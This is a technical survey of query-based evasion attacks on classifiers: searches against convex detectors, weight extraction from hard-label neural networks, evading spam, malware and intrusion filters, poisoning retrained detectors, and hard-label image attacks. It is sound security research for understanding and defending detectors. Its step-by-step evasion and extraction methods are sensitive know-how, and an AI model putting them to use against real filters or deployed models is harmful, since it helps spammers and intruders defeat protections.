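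This does not conflict with Goyal and Rademacher, because the class of all convex regions is not efficiently learnable. A defender with limited training data has to choose from a smaller class, which helps the attacker. Vorobeychik and Li tested this on the Enron email collection with naive Bayes filters and support vector machines, and the results broadly matched the theory, more closely for the support vector machines. But they measured success by average error on ordinary inputs, so a copy that did well could still be wrong about the unusual messages near the boundary that a spammer needs.

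### Recovering neural networks from labels

A neural network's boundary depends on a finite list of weights, and some attacks can recover those weights from labels alone. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, gave the first such attack, which takes exponential time. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, claim polynomial time and queries, and they extracted all 935,370 parameters of an image classifier. They assume that the attacker knows the architecture and may query any real-valued input, that the network computes with high precision, and that it consists of fully connected layers of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. The attack follows the decision boundary to find its bends, each of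 which marks a point where some neuron switches on or off. The polynomial claim therefore also requires that the attacker can find bends for every neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, trained 20-layer networks and found neurons whose probability of switching fell exponentially with depth. If such a neuron is almost always on, missing it causes errors in later layers. Their remedy recovers a network that matches the original only as long as these neurons do not switch. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) makes grouping the bends by neuron several orders of magnitude faster, but it does not make the bends easier to find.

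Extraction also takes many more queries than an L1 evasion search. At each bend, Carlini and colleagues' attacker measures the slope of the boundary on both sides, using about one binary search per input feature for each side. Their image classifier has 3,072 inputs and 832 hidden neurons, and each neuron requires at least two bends, so the attack needs more than 10 million binary searches. Against a convex flagged region with the same number of features, the random-order search with L = 10 takes at most about 6,240 queries on average.

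## Which real detectors have a convex side, and do the assumptions hold for them?

Many standard detectors have a convex region, but it is usually the accepted one. An attacker then needs the randomised cutting method or one of its faster successors, not multiline search. Nelson and colleagues list the following detectors as convex-inducing, without saying which region is convex in each:

| Detector | Flags an input if | Convex region |
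|---|---|---|
| Linear filter | a weighted sum of its features is too high | both |
| Hypersphere | it lies outside a sphere around normal data | accepted |
| Log-concave density | it is too improbable under a model of normal data | accepted |
| Bounded PCA | it strays too far from the main patterns in normal data | accepted |
| Quadratic, A positive semidefinite | xᵀAx + bᵀx + c ≥ 0 | accepted |
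| Quadratic, A negative semidefinite | xᵀAx + bᵀx + c ≥ 0 | flagged |
| Several linear rules | any one rule fires | accepted |
| Several linear rules | all the rules fire | flagged |

Anomaly detectors tend to accept a convex region because they model normal behaviour as one compact cluster and flag everything outside it. For example, a PCA detector uses principal component analysis to find the few directions in which normal network traffic varies most. It flags traffic too far from the flat subspace spanned by those directions, so it accepts a thick slab around that subspace.

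A density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function, and the points where a concave function exceeds a threshold form a convex set. Nelson and colleagues also allow densities that are only unimodal (single-peaked), but with two or more features, a single peak doesn't guarantee a convex set. Suppose the density falls as √|x₁| + √|x₂| grows, so that its only peak is at (0, 0), and the detector accepts points where this sum is at most 1. It accepts (1, 0) and (0, 1) but flags their midpoint, where the sum is about 1.41.

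Quadratic classifiers arise when a defender models normal and malicious inputs as two Gaussian distributions and flags inputs that are more probable under the malicious one. If malicious inputs vary more than normal ones in every direction, A is positive semidefinite (xᵀAx is never negative) and the accepted region is convex. If they vary less in every direction, as they might in a spam campaign that uses a single template, the flagged region is convex. If they vary more in some directions and less in others, neither region is convex in general. For example, a detector that flags points where x₁² − x₂² ≥ 1 flags (2, 0) and (−2, 0) but accepts their midpoint, (0, 0). It also accepts (2, 2) and (2, −2) but flags their midpoint, (2, 0).

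### When the attacker knows the exact shape

The query counts for convex regions assume that the attacker knows only that a region is convex. An attacker who also knows the type of detector can need far fewer queries. If the accepted region is a sphere, the attacker can start from its accepted instance x⁻ and move up and down in one feature until it reaches the boundary on both sides. The midpoint between these two boundary points has the same value in that feature as the sphere's centre. Repeating this for 100 features takes 200 binary searches, or about 4,000 queries if each search takes 20. The distance from the centre to any of the boundary points is then the radius. For a general convex accepted region, the method of Lee and colleagues needed around 50 million queries at the accuracy that its proof requires.

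An ellipsoid takes more queries because a quadratic boundary in 100 dimensions has 5,150 free parameters. Finding one boundary point per parameter, at 20 queries each, takes about 103,000 queries.

### Detectors built to have a convex region

Some classifiers have a convex region by design. Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues, in *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine* (2014), train up to 100 linear rules together and flag an input if any rule fires, so the accepted region is a convex polytope. They use several rules because malicious inputs often come from unrelated sources, and each source can have its own rule. Training requires every rule to accept a normal example, but only one rule to flag a malicious example.

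On a set of malicious and harmless web addresses with 2.3 million features, the method had an error rate of 1.32 per cent after three minutes of computing. A rival method that also combines several linear rules had an error rate of 2.20 per cent, and a standard non-linear support vector machine did not finish within two weeks. However, the version that Kantchelian and colleagues tested does not guarantee a convex region, because it uses two polytopes, one around the normal examples and one around the malicious ones, and subtracts one score from the other. If the two scores were |x₁| and |x₂|, for instance, the detector would flag every point where |x₁| > |x₂|, and neither the flagged region nor the unflagged one would be convex. The experiments also did not include evasion attempts.

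*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) uses convexity as a defence. Its network computes a convex score g(x) and flags x if the score is positive, so the accepted region is convex. The score is convex because the network uses ReLU neurons and has no negative weights between hidden layers.

A convex function never falls below its tangent plane. If x is a flagged input and δ is a change to it, then

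g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ,

where ∇g(x) is the gradient. The network therefore still flags the altered input if the size of δ is less than

r = g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖\*.

For changes measured in L1, the norm ‖·‖\* is the largest absolute value among the gradient's components. For L2 it is the gradient's length, and for L∞ it is the sum of the components' absolute values. The defender can compute r, a lower bound on the MAC, from a single gradient.

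For example, the score g(x) = √(x₁² + x₂²) − 1 is positive outside a circle of radius 1. At the target instance (3, 4), the score is 4 and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8). The formula gives 4 for L2, which equals the MAC. It gives 5 for L1, where the MAC is 5.59, and 2.86 for L∞, where the MAC is 3.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the convex network on Malimg, a collection of malware files turned into images with one pixel per byte. All the methods they compared were highly accurate when there were no attacks. An L1 radius of r means that a malware author could change any r bytes of the file without escaping detection. The convex network's L1 radii were about 100 times larger than those from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input. Each radius took 0.003 seconds to compute, compared with more than 110 seconds for smoothing. Pfrommer and colleagues expect little immediate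 practical effect, because reordering a few unrelated instructions can change a great many bytes.

On Malimg and on handwritten digits, the accepted region is convex in pixel space. The network that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs first adds each pixel's distance from the average, |x − μ|, to its input. The accepted region is convex in this larger space but not necessarily in the original one. For example, with a single pixel and the score 1 − |x − μ|, the network would accept all values at least 1 away from the average on either side, which form two separate intervals.

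Without the additional features, the network reached only 73.4 per cent accuracy on its own training photographs. Yet some convex region separates the cats from the dogs perfectly, because no cat in the training set is a weighted average of the dogs, and no dog is a weighted average of the cats. We can infer little about cats and dogs from this, though. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that when there are at least as many features as examples, a convex region is certain to separate even randomly placed points.

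### The ten open questions of 2010

The longer 2010 paper by Nelson and colleagues contains theorems and algorithms but no experiments on a real or simulated detector. Lowd and Meek had earlier measured query counts on two spam filters, but those were linear classifiers with yes-or-no features.

In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson and colleagues pose ten open questions. The first five keep the original assumptions:

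1. Do the upper and lower bounds on the number of queries match, and does a deterministic method with polynomially many queries exist for all convex-inducing classifiers?
2. Can an attacker efficiently evade any family larger than the convex-inducing one?
3. What about support vector machines with a known non-linear kernel?
4. Which properties of a non-convex region make evasion hard?
5. For which families is learning the boundary as easy as evading it?

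Questions 2 to 4 concern detectors with no convex side. On the first half of question 1, searching directions in random order brings the average number of queries close to the minimum when the flagged region is convex, but a gap remains when the accepted region is convex. On the second half, the older reduction by Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver is deterministic and polynomial if the attacker knows a small accepted ball. Together with multiline search, it answers that half for L1 cost.

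Spheres suggest an answer to question 5. Learning a sphere takes a number of queries roughly proportional to D. The minimum number of queries needed to evade a linear classifier under L2 cost also grows in proportion to D, and a very large sphere looks almost flat to the attacker.

The other five questions are about how the attacker can use sample data (6) or more informative answers (7), and how it copes with random answers (8), a requirement to send real objects (9), and a classifier that retrains (10).

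These difficulties matter less to defenders who test their own filters. They can feed feature values straight into the classifier, switch off retraining and make as many queries as they like without hiding them. Nelson and colleagues see this kind of analysis as the main use of their algorithms.

### Messages that nobody could write

A spammer can query a filter only by writing an email, from which the filter computes the feature values. Some of the queries in multiline search are combinations of feature values that no email could produce.

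The vertex lemma can then fail. Suppose two features count how often each of two spam words occurs, the target message contains each word once, and the filter flags any message whose counts sum to more than 0.5. At an L1 cost of 1.5, the corner (−0.5, 1) is accepted, as the lemma predicts, but no email can have a word count of −0.5. The spammer has to delete both words, at an L1 cost of 2. A search limited to real messages that differ from the target in one word count would never find this solution, because deleting either word alone leaves the message flagged.

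Limits on features create the same problem even when the features are continuous. If each of 100 features can only increase, and by at most 1 unit, the part of the cost ball of size 5 within these limits has more than 75 million corners. There is one for each choice of five features to raise by the full unit. Proving the lower bound as before would require checking all of these corners.

Features that depend on each other are easier to deal with. Adding a word also makes a message longer, and replacing a word with a synonym changes two word counts. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, object that Lp costs count a synonym replacement as two unrelated changes, and propose a cost function that allows for substitutions.

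Multiline search can do so too if the attacker defines a message's cost as the lowest total cost of the edits that turn the target into it. The search directions are then single edits instead of single features. As long as repeating an edit changes the features in proportion, every message of cost C is a weighted average of single-edit messages of cost C, so the proof of the vertex lemma still works. For 100 features, allowing swaps in both directions within 50 pairs of synonyms adds 100 directions to the original 200. With L = 10, the random-order search then needs at most about 363 queries on average instead of 259. The attacker can still repeat an edit only a limited number of times, because a message contains only so many copies of a word to delete.

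The attacker also has to know how the filter computes its features. If the attacker is unaware of some feature, two emails that look equivalent to the attacker can get different labels. Several emails may have identical features, but this does no harm because the filter gives them all the same label.

### Yes-or-no features

Spam filters often record only whether a word is present, and Li and Vorobeychik point out that some of the best malware classifiers also use yes-or-no features. Convexity doesn't help the attacker in this case, because the segment between two lists of zeros and ones contains no third such list. Knowing that two messages are flagged therefore doesn't show whether any other message is. Binary search doesn't help either, because each feature has only two possible values.

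For linear filters, Lowd and Meek's algorithm still finds a message whose cost is within a factor of 2 of the minimum if every word costs the same to change. (*Classifier Evasion* calls this "2-IMAC searchable", but under that paper's definition the term would mean a factor of 3.) Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, as Li and Vorobeychik note. When words have different costs, even an attacker who knows all the filter's weights has to solve a version of the knapsack problem to find the lowest-cost set of changes that lowers the score enough. This gives a defender little protection, since good approximation methods for the problem exist once the weights are known.

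### Noisy, missing and unusually helpful answers

A single wrong answer can make multiline search fail. If the filter flags a message it would normally accept, the attacker may permanently drop the best direction or set the lower bound on the MAC too high.

If errors are independent, the attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. If one answer in ten is wrong and each query is sent 15 times, the probability that every majority answer in a 259-query search is correct is over 99 per cent. The search then takes 3,885 queries. Repetition does not help if the filter derives its random choice from the message itself, because identical copies always get the same answer.

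A majority vote also needs more and more repetitions near a fuzzy boundary, where the chance of acceptance rises gradually from 0 to 1 and passes through one half. The attacker also has to decide what counts as success. Nelson and colleagues suggest minimising the cost of a message plus λ times a probability. Their printed formula uses the probability that the classifier accepts the message, but it makes sense only with the probability that the classifier flags it. Suppose a message with a cost of 5 gets through half the time and one with a cost of 6 always does. The attacker should choose the first if λ is below 2 and the second if λ is higher. Nelson and colleagues leave open whether randomised classifiers provably require more queries.

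A third possible answer does not prevent an attacker from using multiline search. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues describe the spam filter SpamBayes, which compares a message's score with two thresholds and labels it spam, legitimate or unsure. An attacker can treat "unsure" as flagged, and also learns from that label that the score lies between the thresholds.

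A filter that reveals the score itself helps the attacker much more. If the score is linear, D + 1 queries (101 for 100 features) are enough to solve for all the weights. If it is convex and smooth near the target, as in many feature-convex networks, the same number of queries gives a close estimate of the gradient. The attacker can then calculate the defender's robustness radius and use it as an estimated lower bound on the MAC.

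If an intrusion detector alerts only its operator, the attacker may be unable to see how it classifies queries. The attacker then has to train a copy on sample data and cannot check it against the real detector near the lowest-cost instance that evades detection.

### Retraining

Defenders typically retrain spam and intrusion detectors on new data at regular intervals, as Huang and colleagues note. After retraining, the attacker can no longer combine old and new answers, because a direction it dropped earlier may now be the best one and an old lower bound may be false.

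A short search can finish between two rounds of retraining. An attacker who is unsure whether the filter has changed can resubmit the accepted message and query the 2D corners at the final lower bound again. With D = 100 features, this takes 201 queries, and if all the answers are as expected, the result is valid for the current filter. Finishing between rounds of retraining is much less practical when the accepted region is convex, because 50 million queries take about 19 months at one query per second.

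Retraining also gives the attacker a way to move the boundary. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on a PCA detector in which the attacker adds harmless traffic along the route they later plan to flood. The detector learns that traffic on this route normally varies a lot, so the later flood no longer stands out. In a slower version, the attacker increases the extra traffic a little each week. Growth of 5 or 15 per cent a week made the detector miss significantly more floods within a few weeks, while slower growth took many weeks but was harder to notice. Li and Vorobeychik report that Kloft and Laskov showed similar small steps can shift detectors that accept everything near a central point. Both kinds of detector accept a convex region, but the attacker does not have to search for its boundary.

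If a defender labeled every suspicious query as malicious and retrained on those labels, the filter would start to block legitimate messages, because some of the queries lie in the accepted region. Nelson and colleagues point out that this would itself be a successful attack. In their tenth question, they ask whether a retrained classifier converges to the right boundary under such queries.

Li and Vorobeychik consider ordinary retraining a weak defence, because attackers adapt quickly and labelling new data is expensive. In their own method, the defender simulates the attacker's best response to the current classifier, adds the resulting messages to the training data and repeats. If the process converges, it minimises an upper bound on the loss that the simulated attacker can cause. In experiments on spam filtering and digit recognition, it performed nearly as well as a much slower exact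 method. The final classifier may be harder to evade, but once the defender deploys it, it is as fixed as any other, so an attacker can search it in the same way.

### Queries that give the attacker away

The proofs still hold if the defender watches the queries, but multiline search is easy to recognise because the attacker sends hundreds of messages that each differ from the target instance in one feature. A defender who finds two messages that change the same feature by equal amounts in opposite directions can average them to recover the target instance.

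An attacker that insists on a guarantee can do little to disguise this. If the flagged region is an L1 ball that reaches the best accepted instance, whose cost is C⁻, the attacker needs 2D flagged queries, and in each one a single feature must account for a cost of at least C⁻/(1 + ε). Since the filter flags only messages that cost less than C⁻, more than 90 per cent of each query's cost comes from one feature when ε = 0.1. With 100 features, the attacker has to send at least 200 such messages, even if it spreads them over many accounts and mixes in others.

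An attacker that uses the cutting method against a convex accepted region is less conspicuous in this respect, because its random walk moves through accepted messages, which at first are spread widely over the region. The number of queries is more likely to reveal the attack.

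## What carries over to classifiers with no convex side?

If neither region is convex, binary search still finds accepted instances at lower and lower cost, but the attacker can no longer infer anything about the inside of the cost ball from its flagged corners. The attacker therefore has no lower bound on the MAC and cannot tell how close to it the search has come.

The earlier two-feature filter flags the region where −10 < x₁ < 3, x₂ > −8 and x₁ + x₂ < 4.5. If it also accepts a small pocket inside that region, where both features lie between 0.8 and 1, multiline search still sends the same 8 queries, gets the same answers and returns (3.08, 0), supposedly within 9 per cent of the minimum cost. But the lowest-cost accepted instance is now (0.8, 0.8), with an L1 cost of 1.6, so the cost of (3.08, 0) is nearly twice the minimum.

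Dropping directions is no longer safe either. If the pocket lay on the first axis, between x₁ = 1.5 and x₁ = 1.7, the filter would still flag (2, 0), and the attacker would wrongly conclude that it flags everything between (2, 0) and the target. A binary search along a ray finds a point where the label changes, but not necessarily the nearest one.

Nelson and colleagues doubt that an efficient search exists even for all classifiers with a connected flagged or accepted region, because the cost can have many local minima over such a region. In the example, a very thin accepted corridor from the pocket to the outside would connect the accepted region without changing any of the eight answers.

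Knowing that pockets have a minimum size helps the attacker little. Suppose every pocket is at least as large as a cost ball of radius r, and the attacker wants to rule out pockets up to a cost of 10r. At least (9/2)^D non-overlapping balls of radius r fit in that space, because with fewer there would always be room for another. Each query can rule out only one of them, so with D = 100 features the attacker needs more than 10⁶⁵ queries. The bound is the same for L1 and L2 costs.

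To do better, the attacker has to know something else about the classifier. For a support vector machine with a known non-linear kernel, Nelson and colleagues suggest looking for the support vectors, the training examples that determine the boundary. If there are only a few, finding them is enough to reconstruct the classifier.

### One convex region per class

Some classifiers with many classes are more convex than they seem. Xiao, Stibor and Eckert, in *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers*, consider a program that sorts email into topics such as sports, politics, lifestyle and spam. It computes a linear score w_k · x + b_k for each of K classes and picks the class with the highest score. Comparing class k's score with each of the others gives a set of linear inequalities, so the region where the program picks class k is a convex polytope.

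The theory for two classes therefore covers much of this case. A spammer who will settle for any topic other than spam faces a convex flagged region and can use multiline search. A spammer who wants the message filed under lifestyle faces a convex accepted region and can use the cutting method if they have a lifestyle message to start from.

Xiao and colleagues consider an attacker who has only the target instance and wants a low-cost way to disguise it as each other class. They prove that, under L1 cost with equal weights, changing a single feature is enough to reach the nearest other class. By the vertex lemma, this also holds for unequal weights. Reaching the remaining classes may require changing more than one feature. Suppose four classes have the scores 0, 3x₁ − 3, 3x₂ − 3 and 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3, and the target is (0, 0), in the first class. Raising x₁ alone reaches the second class at a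 cost of 1, and raising x₂ alone reaches the third at the same cost. Reaching the fourth requires changing both features, at a cost of at least 1.5.

Their algorithm reaches the fourth class by searching again from instances it has already found. From (1, 0), it raises x₂ and enters that class at (1, 0.5), which happens to be optimal. It runs a branching binary search along each feature. If the midpoint has the same class as one end, the search continues between the midpoint and the other end. If the midpoint belongs to a third class, the search continues in both halves.

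Xiao and colleagues bound the work at the order of (U − L)/ε · D · K · I, where U − L is the range of each feature, ε is the width at which a line search stops (an absolute distance here, not a ratio) and I is the number of rounds. This bound is loose, which matters because the factor 1/ε would disqualify the method as efficient. A line meets each convex class in a single stretch, so it crosses at most K − 1 boundaries, and the search needs about log₂((U − L)/ε) steps to locate each one. For ten classes, a range of 200,000 and ε = 1, that makes at most about 162 steps per line instead of 200,000.

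Xiao and colleagues tested the algorithm with a limit of 10,000 queries. In one experiment, it disguised "for sale" messages as posts from 19 other newsgroups, using counts of 61,188 words as features. The changes were on average 79 per cent larger than the minimum needed, which the researchers computed from the classifier's weights. The attacker could not try every word once, because there were more words than queries. In the other experiment, the algorithm altered photographs of one woman so that a classifier misidentified her as one of nine other people. With 100 features, the changes were on average 51 per cent larger than the minimum.

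### Combining linear rules

A detector that flags an input when most of its linear rules fire can lack a convex side even with two features. One such detector has three rules, which fire when x₁ > 0, when x₂ > 0 and when x₁ + x₂ < 1. At least two of them fire at (2, 2) and at (−3, 1), but only one fires at the midpoint, (−0.5, 1.5). Only one fires at (−1, 3) and at (3, −1), but two fire at the midpoint, (1, 1).

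Zhang, Huang and Chan (2014) report in *Hardness of evasion of multiple classifier system with non-linear classifiers* that many studies found combinations of linear classifiers harder to evade than single ones. Stevens and Lowd (2013) study this question in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers*. A counting argument shows how large the difference can be when features are yes-or-no.

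Suppose all 100 features of the target instance are 0, each change costs 1, and the filter flags a message only if two linear rules both fire. The first rule fires on every message except the one with all features at 1, which costs 100 and which the attacker knows is accepted. The second fires on every message except a secret message v, which has ten features at 1. It adds up the features that are 1 in v, subtracts all the others, and fires if the result is below 9.5. This works because only v reaches 10.

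The filter flags every query except these two messages, so the attacker can find v only by guessing among about 17 trillion candidates. Until it does, its cost stays at ten times the minimum. Against a single linear filter, Lowd and Meek's algorithm would guarantee a cost of at most twice the minimum. If the features could take any real value, the two rules would define a convex flagged region, and multiline search would work.

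### Neural networks that reveal only a label

Most research on query-based evasion now concerns neural networks that classify images. The target instance is the original photograph, the flagged region contains the images that the network still labels correctly, and the accepted region contains the images it labels wrongly. In a "targeted" attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, so only images given that label count as accepted. Unless the network was built to be convex, neither region is known to be convex.

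*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced HopSkipJump, an attack that begins much like multiline search. As *Back in Black* (2021) describes it, the attacker adds random noise to the photograph until the label changes, then runs a binary search between the two images to find the boundary. The attacker then queries random points nearby, estimates the slope of the boundary from their labels, takes a step in a better direction and repeats.

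RayS (Chen, 2020) is closer still to multiline search. It works with L∞ cost and considers only directions that change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. It starts with all values going up, then reverses the changes in large blocks of values, followed by progressively smaller blocks, and keeps each reversal that shortens the distance to the boundary. Before measuring that distance, RayS queries the new ray once at the best distance so far. If the label there is still correct, it discards the reversal without a binary search.

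The random-order search makes almost the same test, but it relies on the flagged region being convex. Against a neural network, a discarded ray might still pass through a wrongly labelled region closer to the starting point.

RayS finds the best direction against a linear classifier if its first ray crosses the boundary and it later flips each sign individually. Each flip then changes the speed of approach to the boundary by a fixed amount, regardless of the other signs. For a general convex flagged region, the best of the 2^D sign directions still achieves the MAC under L∞ cost. But the lowest-cost exit can be near any of those directions, so flipping signs one block at a time can miss it.

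### Guarantees that fall short of the MAC

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, try to supply the theory that RayS lacked. They argue that RayS's sign flips gradually recover the signs of the network's gradient, which an attacker with full access could compute directly. Flipping blocks of pixels together works because neighbouring pixels often have gradients of the same sign. When a block contains both signs, their effects partly cancel.

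Liu and colleagues bound the number of random sign directions that must be sampled to find one whose cosine with the gradient is at least ζ. The bound grows like e^(C·D·ζ²) for some constant C of at least 1. With C = 1, an image of 3,072 values and ζ = 0.1, a 50% chance of finding such a direction takes about 1.5 × 10¹³ samples (the paper prints this as 1.5¹³, which is only about 195). The theorem is stated for every gradient, but it fails if the gradient is concentrated on one value. Every sign direction then has a cosine of about ±0.018 with the gradient, so no number of samples will reach 0.1. Even perfect knowledge of the gradient's signs would not guarantee a near-minimal cost, because the gradient describes the network only close to one point.

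Another family of attacks tries to shorten the distance to the boundary by changing the ray's direction step by step. Measuring this distance by binary search takes many queries, as Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*. The Sign-OPT attack avoids most of these queries by turning the ray slightly and querying it once at the old distance. If the classifier returns a wrong label there, the turn has shortened the distance. Sign-OPT combines about 200 such answers to choose its next move. Ma and colleagues add information from surrogate models, which are other networks that the attacker can inspect in full.

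Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add momentum to ray search in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, so each move partly continues the earlier ones. They prove that an idealised version of their attack, ARS-OPT, shrinks the gap to the shortest distance at a rate of 1/T² over T steps if the distance is a smooth and convex function of the direction vector.

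That condition almost never holds. The distance to the boundary along a ray does not depend on the length of the vector that gives the ray's direction, and a smooth function with this property can be convex only where it is constant. Suppose the boundary is flat and crosses the first axis at a right angle, at distance 1. The vectors (0.01, 0) and (1, 1) give distances of 1 and 1.41, so convexity would require their midpoint to give at most 1.21, but it gives 1.41. The theorem therefore covers only boundaries that are equally far away in all the directions concerned, so no direction is better than another.

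### Results from 2025 and 2026

In practice, these attacks find small changes with a few thousand queries. Xu and colleagues attacked two networks trained on the ImageNet photographs, Inception-v4 and Swin Transformer, using 1,000 images. These are the average L2 distances when any wrong label would do:

| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
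|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT, fewer dimensions | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| ARS-OPT with two surrogate models | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

An image for Inception-v4 consists of 268,203 values between 0 and 1. A distance of 3.05 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.006 per value, or 1.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The distance of 44.53 corresponds to about 22 steps.

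Most of the gain comes from searching in a space of 9,408 dimensions or from using surrogate models. Momentum alone does not explain it, since plain ARS-OPT finishes slightly behind Sign-OPT on Inception-v4. Against CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, ARS-OPT was still at 24.02 after 10,000 queries without surrogates, compared with 8.38 with two surrogates.

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports results for a ResNet-50 network that classifies photographs of places. After 1,000 queries, its best attack reached a distance of 6.9, compared with 16.3 for HopSkipJump. After 10,000 queries, the distances were 2.4 and 5.8.

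Targeted attacks are harder because most rays never reach the required class. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) checked 200 distances along each of 5,000 rays on ImageNet. When they took the signs of the direction from an image of the required class, 10.1 per cent of the rays reached that class, compared with 0.5 per cent when they used an image of some other class. Their attack makes many varied copies of an image of the required class, such as by rotating or cropping it, and tests each ray with one query. If the query fails, the attack drops the ray, although Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the ray might reach the class at another distance. Once a ray succeeds, the attack switches to RayS's search.

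With 5,000 queries and one example image, GuidedRay succeeded in 40.2 per cent of attempts on ImageNet, compared with 35.5 per cent for HopSkipJump and none for RayS. With 30 example images, it succeeded in 77.4 per cent. These attempts could change each pixel value by up to 0.2, a fifth of the full range. On the small images of CIFAR-10, where the limit was 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts. Against CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, it succeeded in only 5.7 per cent, and no competing attack exceeded 1.3 per cent.

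All these figures are upper bounds on the true minimum, and a failed attack does not establish a lower bound. Chen ran RayS on several networks whose defenders had reported high accuracy under attack. The networks' accuracy was up to 28 per cent lower under RayS than under PGD, a standard attack that uses the network's gradients. Even if the flagged region were convex, 10,000 queries could not give a guarantee. For any convex cost, a guarantee takes more queries than there are features, which number 268,203 here.

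### Lower bounds for trained classifiers

A worst-case lower bound is of little use for a family that includes every possible pocket. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) instead ask how many queries an attacker needs against the classifier that a given learning algorithm produces from random training data. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm, the data distribution and the correct label of every input, but not the training examples.

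In Głuch and Urbanke's model, the attacker makes q queries, then commits to a rule that moves every input by at most ε. The attack succeeds if the rule causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could cause, and it must succeed for 99 per cent of training sets. In the convex theory, by contrast, the attacker has only one target instance and faces the worst classifier in the family.

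Their general lower bound follows from counting answers. With q yes-or-no answers, a deterministic attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. If each rule works against at most a share s of the classifiers that training might produce, all of them together work against at most a share 2^q · s. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker therefore needs at least

log₂((1 − κ)/s)

queries. If no single rule works against more than one classifier in a million, for example, this gives 20 queries. The bound is high when training can produce many classifiers that require different attacks.

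A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, has this property. Głuch and Urbanke place the two classes on parallel line segments of length m and draw 2m training examples. The boundary between the segments is jagged, and its shape at each point depends only on the examples nearby, so an attacker learns nothing about one stretch by querying another. They prove that an attack close enough to the best possible one needs a number of queries at least proportional to m. If the defender fits a straight line to the same data, an attacker can locate that line with two binary searches, however large m is.

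They also study a simple neural network that separates two concentric spheres and has an ellipsoid as its boundary. They argue that an attacker needs at least on the order of D queries, and expect about D² to be enough because describing an ellipsoid takes roughly that many numbers. The proof replaces the network's errors with a single randomly placed cap of a sphere, and extending the argument from the cap to the ellipsoid relies on a conjecture.

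For a broader class of learning algorithms, the lower bound on queries rises with the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier errs on a share δ of ordinary inputs and full knowledge would let an attacker cause errors on a share η, the attacker needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. The constant C limits how much more likely an error is at any one point near the data than on average. An earlier experiment on the spheres, with 500 features, estimated δ at 10⁻²⁰ and η at one half. With C = 1, these values give a lower bound of only 64 queries.

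Defenders can also add randomness deliberately. Głuch and Urbanke describe a defence that works with any classifier and at most doubles its error rate. It forces an attacker to make at least on the order of d/(√D · ε) queries, where d is the distance between the classes, D is the number of features and ε is the furthest the attacker can move an input. With 100 features, and ignoring the constant factor, this bound guarantees 1,000 queries only if ε is at most a ten-thousandth of d.
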